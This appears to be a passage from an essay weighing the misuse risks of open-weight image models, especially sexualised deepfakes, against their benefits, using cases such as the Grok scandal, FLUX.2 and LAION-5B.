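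Later models are harder to assess. Black Forest Labs used Cinder's comparison of FLUX.2 with rival open-weight models to help assess marginal risk. The FLUX.2 models seem to add little such risk, because someone who wants forbidden images can already download a model that produces them more readily.

But the result depends on which rival a developer is compared with, because any developer can look good beside a sufficiently careless one. The test also compared the models before anyone had fine-tuned them, and a model that produces better pictures might become the more dangerous one after fine-tuning.

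Small increases in the ease of misuse can also add up. Suppose each new open-weight model makes convincing fakes 10% easier to produce than the one before. No single release adds much, but after ten releases the fakes are about 2.6 times as easy to make. A developer that compares its model only with the previous one will miss this cumulative increase. Comparing the model with what existed several years ago, as well as with its current rivals, would at least show the longer trend.

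### When similar models are already available

Nobody can withdraw the old models, so some people argue that safeguards on new ones are pointless. Determined offenders can keep using an old model, so the dispute is mainly about casual offenders. Kamachee and colleagues expect small obstacles to deter them.

The Grok scandal provides more direct evidence on this than the comparison with online piracy, although Kamachee and colleagues collected their data before it happened and mention it only in a footnote. By December 2025, anyone with a decent graphics card could already download a model and make fake nudes, and nudify websites had served people without one for years. Even so, a free Grok feature inside a popular social network led to millions of sexualised images within days, which suggests that ease of use matters as well as availability. Many of the people who used it had probably never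 installed an image model or paid a nudify service, and they took part because they only had to type one sentence.

The abuse became more convenient, and the public setting also turned it into a kind of game. Nobody knows how many users moved to other tools when X restricted the feature. Friction is very effective against casual abuse if most of them stopped, but it achieved less if most moved to a nudify site, although even then their pictures would no longer appear under the victim's own posts.

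Kamachee and colleagues also argue that early choices set habits that others follow. Their example is LAION-5B, the image collection behind the first Stable Diffusion. LAION published it in March 2022, researchers found CSAM in it in December 2023, and LAION released a cleaned version in August 2024. By then, developers had trained many models on the original, and people still use some of them. The example supports taking care before the first release, but it also illustrates the opposing view, because cleaning the dataset did not change existing models.

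A safeguard can have legal value even when people get around it. Someone who deliberately removes one can't easily claim to have made a forbidden picture by accident, and a law can target the removal itself.

### The benefits of open weights

None of this establishes that open-weight models do more harm than good, and Kamachee and colleagues say they don't draw that conclusion. Casper and colleagues give DeepSeek R1, a Chinese language model, as an example of the benefits. Its public weights let independent researchers study the safety of a system close to the best of its time.

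The same lack of monitoring that protects abusers also gives other users privacy. Solaiman and colleagues list API monitoring both as a way to stop misuse and as a surveillance concern.

Supporters also argue that open weights prevent a few companies from controlling the technology. Black Forest Labs, which has a commercial interest in this argument, calls open research the foundation of competition, innovation and security. The Grok case partly supports the argument, because everybody depends on a company's judgement when it alone controls a model, and xAI's judgement was poor. But publishing the weights wouldn't have protected the women in those pictures, and it would have made the later restrictions much less useful.

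Safeguards against NCII can also block legitimate sexual content. Adults may want to make explicit pictures of themselves or of invented people, and a model needs nearly the same abilities for this as for NCII. An operator can try to check for consent, however imperfectly. Because a safeguard in the weights can't do this, it has to either suppress the consensual uses too or leave the abusive ones possible.

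The benefits and harms are also difficult to compare. Downloads and published research are some evidence of the benefits, but no one has measured how much privacy or competition open image models have created. Most deepfake victims aren't the people who gain from the model, so even a large overall benefit wouldn't compensate them.

Kamachee and colleagues want developers to add safeguards and want distribution platforms to moderate what they host, without a ban on powerful open-weight models. Some of these measures cost far more than others. A large company can run a hosted preview for months before it publishes a model, while a university group may be able to afford only data filtering and some testing. A law that required every developer to take all of these measures would favour the large companies whose power open weights could help to limit.
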